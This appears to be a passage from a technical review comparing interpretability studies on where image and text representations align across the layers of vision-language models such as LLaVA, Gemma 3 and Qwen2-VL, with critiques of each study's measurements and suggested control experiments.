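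Late layers can be misleading too. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), image patches at layers 26–28 decoded to commas and words such as "a" and "in". After a component common to text was removed, the patches decoded to words such as "bench" and "refrigerator". These are only examples, but they suggest that a large common component can hide content from the logit lens, as it can from cosine similarity. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) reports that the depth at which meaningful words appear in LLaVA varies between objects, so an average such as layer 25.7 does not apply to all of them.

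Neo and colleagues also tested when the model uses the image tokens. They blocked attention from an object's patches and their immediate neighbours to the last token of the prompt, about ten layers at a time. On 100 questions about objects, blocking attention in layers 1–10 had no effect. Blocking it in layers 15–24 had the largest effect, reducing performance to 82% of normal, while blocking it in layers 21–31 reduced performance to 89%. The model seems to extract much of the object's identity before the layer at which the logit lens works best, though the difference between 82% and 89% is only about seven questions.

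### Apples, oranges and white noise

Wybitul and colleagues argue that the image and text representations of many concepts align from layer 1. Their first test used photographs and Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. To represent "apple" at a given layer, they averaged the hidden states of the word's tokens and subtracted the average for 100 other words. To represent an image, they subtracted the average patch vector of a plain grey image from each patch vector, then averaged the results. They used cosine similarity to compare each of the words "apple" and "orange" with 100 photographs of apples, 100 photographs of oranges and 100 images of white noise.

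The cosine similarities varied erratically, but in the early and late layers each word was reliably more similar to photographs of its own fruit than to photographs of the other. At roughly layers 15–22, both words were more similar to white noise than to photographs of either fruit.

The dip in the middle layers seems to come from how the patches combine rather than from a loss of alignment. When Wybitul and colleagues used the most similar single patch instead of the average patch, the correct fruit scored higher at every layer, although by less in the middle. The dip did not occur in InternVL 3 8B with either measurement.

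Subtracting the grey image's vector may explain part of the anomaly, because photographs probably share a component that a grey image lacks, and the subtraction would leave it in place. If that component points away from both words, photographs of both fruits will have low cosines with both words. Subtracting the mean vector of many photographs instead would test this. But a component shared by all photographs would not easily explain why the average patches stop distinguishing apples from oranges.

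This test has only two concepts, and colour alone could separate them, especially since "orange" is also the name of a colour. Colour may matter most in the early layers. Krojer and colleagues found that colour words made up 5–6% of the words closest to image tokens in early layers, but only about 3% in later ones.

### Images synthesised from words

The second test optimises an image to match a word. Starting from a grey image, an optimiser changes the pixels over 600 steps to raise the cosine similarity between the image and word vectors at a chosen layer. The image vector is an average of the patch vectors, weighted towards patches near the centre and patches that already resemble the word.

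Such a search can easily produce an adversarial pattern, which raises the cosine in one model but depicts nothing. To discourage this, Wybitul and colleagues built each image from components at many resolutions, and applied random shifts and noise during the search. They then asked GPT-5, which was not used in the search, what the image showed. If a different model recognises the concept, the match is unlikely to be specific to Gemma.

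They synthesised images for over 100 concepts at layers 1, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. In the main version of the test, the question to GPT-5 included the category, such as "animal".

| Layers | Recognition rates when the question named the category |
|---|---|
| 1, 5 and 10 | Seasons 50–75%, emotions 30–60%, animals and activities 40–50%, most other categories around 25%; famous people, nationalities and language-model tasks near zero |
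| 15 and 20 | A sharp drop in nearly every category that had worked |
| 25 and 30 | Animals, celebrations and cities about 15–25%; most other categories zero |

When the question did not name the category, only animals were reliably recognisable. Their recognition rate was about 45% at layers 1 and 5, near zero at layers 15 and 20, and 35–40% at layers 25 and 30. Oddly, the rate in the late layers was higher when the question did not name the category than when it did. There were only ten animals, so it is uncertain how much the rate recovers in the late layers.

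Wybitul and colleagues argue that guessing cannot explain the results because most categories have dozens of possible answers. But there are only four seasons, so answering "summer" every time would be right for one concept in four. A good control would be to count how often GPT-5 gives the same answer for images synthesised from other words in the category.

Some of the images contain the word itself, written out, instead of a picture of what it names. They are evidence that the model relates writing in an image to text tokens, but not that it relates a picture of a city to the city's name. Wybitul and colleagues did not count these images, though they note that the successes for objects and cities without the hint were often written words.

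The animal results are still strong evidence that some words and images align at layer 1. They show that a matching image exists, but they don't show that ordinary photographs of an animal lie close to its name.

A failed synthesis, by contrast, does not show that the words and images are unaligned. The search may get stuck, or its constraints may rule out the images that would match. Cosine similarity may be the wrong target at that layer, or GPT-5 may fail to recognise a valid image. Wybitul and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds on alignment, so the drop at layers 15 and 20 is not evidence that the words and images are less aligned there.

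Wybitul and colleagues investigated the drop in Gemma's middle layers using the animal concepts. It remained when they replaced the weighted average of the patches with a simple one, and it did not occur in InternVL 3 8B. The search settings differed between layers, but layers 15 and 20 had the same settings as layer 10, where the synthesis worked, so the settings alone cannot explain the drop. They suggest that the search target may be poorly suited to Gemma's middle layers.

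### Nearest words from any layer

Krojer and colleagues' method, LatentLens, finds the caption words closest to each image token. To test whether these words describe the image, they gave GPT-5 the five closest words and the image with the token's region marked. They counted a token as interpretable if at least one word named something in the region, was conceptually related to it, or named something elsewhere in the image. GPT-5 agreed with human annotators in 84% of 1,020 cases.

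They compared LatentLens with the logit lens and with an "embedding lens", which uses the language model's input word vectors. The table gives averages over all the layers they tested in 15 VLMs.

| Method | What it compares image tokens with | Interpretable image tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LatentLens | Caption words in context, from eight layers | 68% |
| Embedding lens | Input word vectors | 32% |
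| Logit lens | Unembedding matrix | 24% |

In the nine VLMs that Krojer and colleagues trained, LatentLens made 60–85% of image tokens interpretable at almost every layer. With the logit lens, less than 25% were interpretable in the early layers, but the share rose steeply in most of the models, reaching 60–80% in the late layers of those based on OLMo. Since both methods were tested on the same models with the same judge, most of this rise must come from the logit lens itself.

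The tuned lens did not help much. It adds a trained linear map at each layer to translate hidden states into the coordinates of the last layer. Only one of the four models tested improved, from 7.1% to 8.9%. One possible reason is that the tuned lens is trained to reproduce the model's final output at each image token, and that output may not describe the patch.

The criterion for interpretability is lenient. Krojer and colleagues trained one adapter only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of an image. About 38% of its image tokens still counted as interpretable, because of a few generic words such as "background" and "outside". The same encoder and language model reached 72% after training on captions. Vague matches may therefore account for some of the 68% average, but probably not most of it.

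The match at the input also appeared early in training. After 1,000 of 12,000 steps, 67% of image tokens were interpretable at the input and layer 1, compared with 17% in deeper layers. By step 6,000, both figures were about 75%. The adapter thus learned to produce interpretable tokens before those in deeper layers became interpretable. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the words that LatentLens finds affect the model's answers.

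### Matches between unequal layers

Krojer and colleagues call the match between early image tokens and later text layers the Mid-Layer Leap. They found it in all six existing VLMs they tested and in the models they trained. In Qwen2-VL-7B, image tokens at the input are closest to text from layer 4, while those from layer 1 onwards are mostly closest to text from the same layer.

The made-up similarity scores in the next table show how an equal-layer curve can miss such a match.

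| | Text layer 0 | Text layer 8 | Text layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image layer 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Image layer 8 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Image layer 16 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Most of the rise in the equal-layer curve, which compares image and text representations at the same layer, comes from changes in the text representations. The curve rises from 0.05 to 0.35 and then 0.40, which could suggest that alignment emerges by layer 8. But the similarity between each image layer and its best-matching text layer rises only from 0.30 to 0.40.

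The layer of the nearest neighbour also depends on the mean vectors, because LatentLens compares hidden states without centring them. If the text mean at layer 16 points closest to the image mean, layer 16 will supply most of the neighbours even if other text layers match the content equally well. This might explain why image tokens from every layer of Qwen2-7B with SigLIP were closest to text from layer 16. Centring the text at each layer before the search would test this explanation.

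Interventions provide evidence that doesn't depend on cosines. Palacios and colleagues made image tokens skip layers by copying their vectors past those layers and blocking the text from attending to the image tokens within them. Skipping the first six layers this way left average performance above 90% of normal in all three models in their main comparison. In text-only tasks, skipping a few early layers reduced performance almost to chance. Image tokens therefore seem to need little of the early processing that text needs, which fits the Mid-Layer Leap.

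They also retrained LLaVA-7B while updating only some of the language model's layers. Training layers 6–16 gave 98.9% of the performance of full training, compared with 93.7% for training all the other layers. This is evidence that the middle layers are important for using images, but it does not show that image tokens first come to resemble text there.

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tested whether image tokens reach a useful form too late. They gave three vision-language models the same tasks with images and with text, such as counting objects in a picture or words in a list. The models were usually more accurate with text, and the image tokens came to resemble the matching text only in later layers. Copying image tokens from later layers back into earlier ones shrank the accuracy gap by about a third on average.

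If the early image tokens had already been as useful as the later ones, copying the later ones back to an earlier layer should not have helped. An image token can therefore be close to a relevant word at the input and still benefit from further processing. However, some of the gain may come from the copied tokens passing through some layers twice, rather than from a closer match with text.

### Why the studies give different answers

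"At which layer do images and text align?" has no single answer, because the studies compare different vectors and use different criteria.

| Study | Criterion | Image information taken from | Text used for comparison | Where alignment appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | Accurate reconstruction and matching feature descriptions | All image tokens | Features from the same layer | Around layer 18 of 26 |
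| Neo and colleagues | Correct class name | Patches of the object | Output vocabulary | Around layer 26 of 33 in LLaVA-1.5 |
| Palacios and colleagues | Similar neighbours | Last token of the prompt | Last token of a prompt with a caption, same layer | Middle layers, such as 6–13 in LLaVA-7B |
| Wybitul and colleagues | Recognisable synthesised image | Weighted average of patches | A single word, same layer | Layer 1, for some concepts |
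| Krojer and colleagues | A related word among the five closest | Random patches | Caption words from eight layers | At the input |

The choice of method probably explains most of the difference between the results of Neo and colleagues and those of Krojer and colleagues. Both groups tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, but Neo and colleagues looked for an exact class name from the output vocabulary, which is a much stricter criterion than the one Krojer and colleagues used, any related word from any text layer.

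The choice of token matters more in the study by Palacios and colleagues. The last token contains no information about the image until attention brings it there, so its curve reflects when that information arrives and how the model uses it. The curve could not reveal a match that image tokens already have at the input.

Wybitul et al. and Venhoff et al. both compare images with text at the same layer, but they disagree about the early layers. One reason is that a synthesised image only needs to match the direction of a word's vector after centring, whereas an autoencoder has to rebuild the whole vector of an ordinary image. The models also differ in that Gemma 3's language model was trained on images, while the one used by Venhoff et al. was not.

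Krojer and colleagues found an early match between image and text representations in nine VLMs, even though the language models were frozen. Replacing the VLMs' adapter with a linear one hardly changed the result. How well image tokens match raw word vectors depends on the language model. With the embedding lens, 34–62% of image tokens were interpretable from the input onwards in the OLMo models, but fewer than 20% were in the Qwen2 models.

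Curves for separately trained vision and language models mostly peak in the middle to late layers. They measure something different from curves for a VLM, because their image layers belong to a vision model that is still processing the pixels, while a VLM's vision encoder finishes that work before layer 1 of the language model. Training also affects the curves. For models trained to match images with captions, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* found that mutual kNN at the final layers was at most 0.016 below the highest score for any pair of layers.

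One could test the dispute directly by centring and rescaling the image tokens from the early layers of Venhoff and colleagues' model, then passing them through the autoencoders of later layers. If a later autoencoder reconstructed them well and its active features described the right images, the apparent early misalignment would come largely from comparing image and text representations at the same layer. If every autoencoder failed, that would support the view that image tokens in that model become text-like only in later layers.
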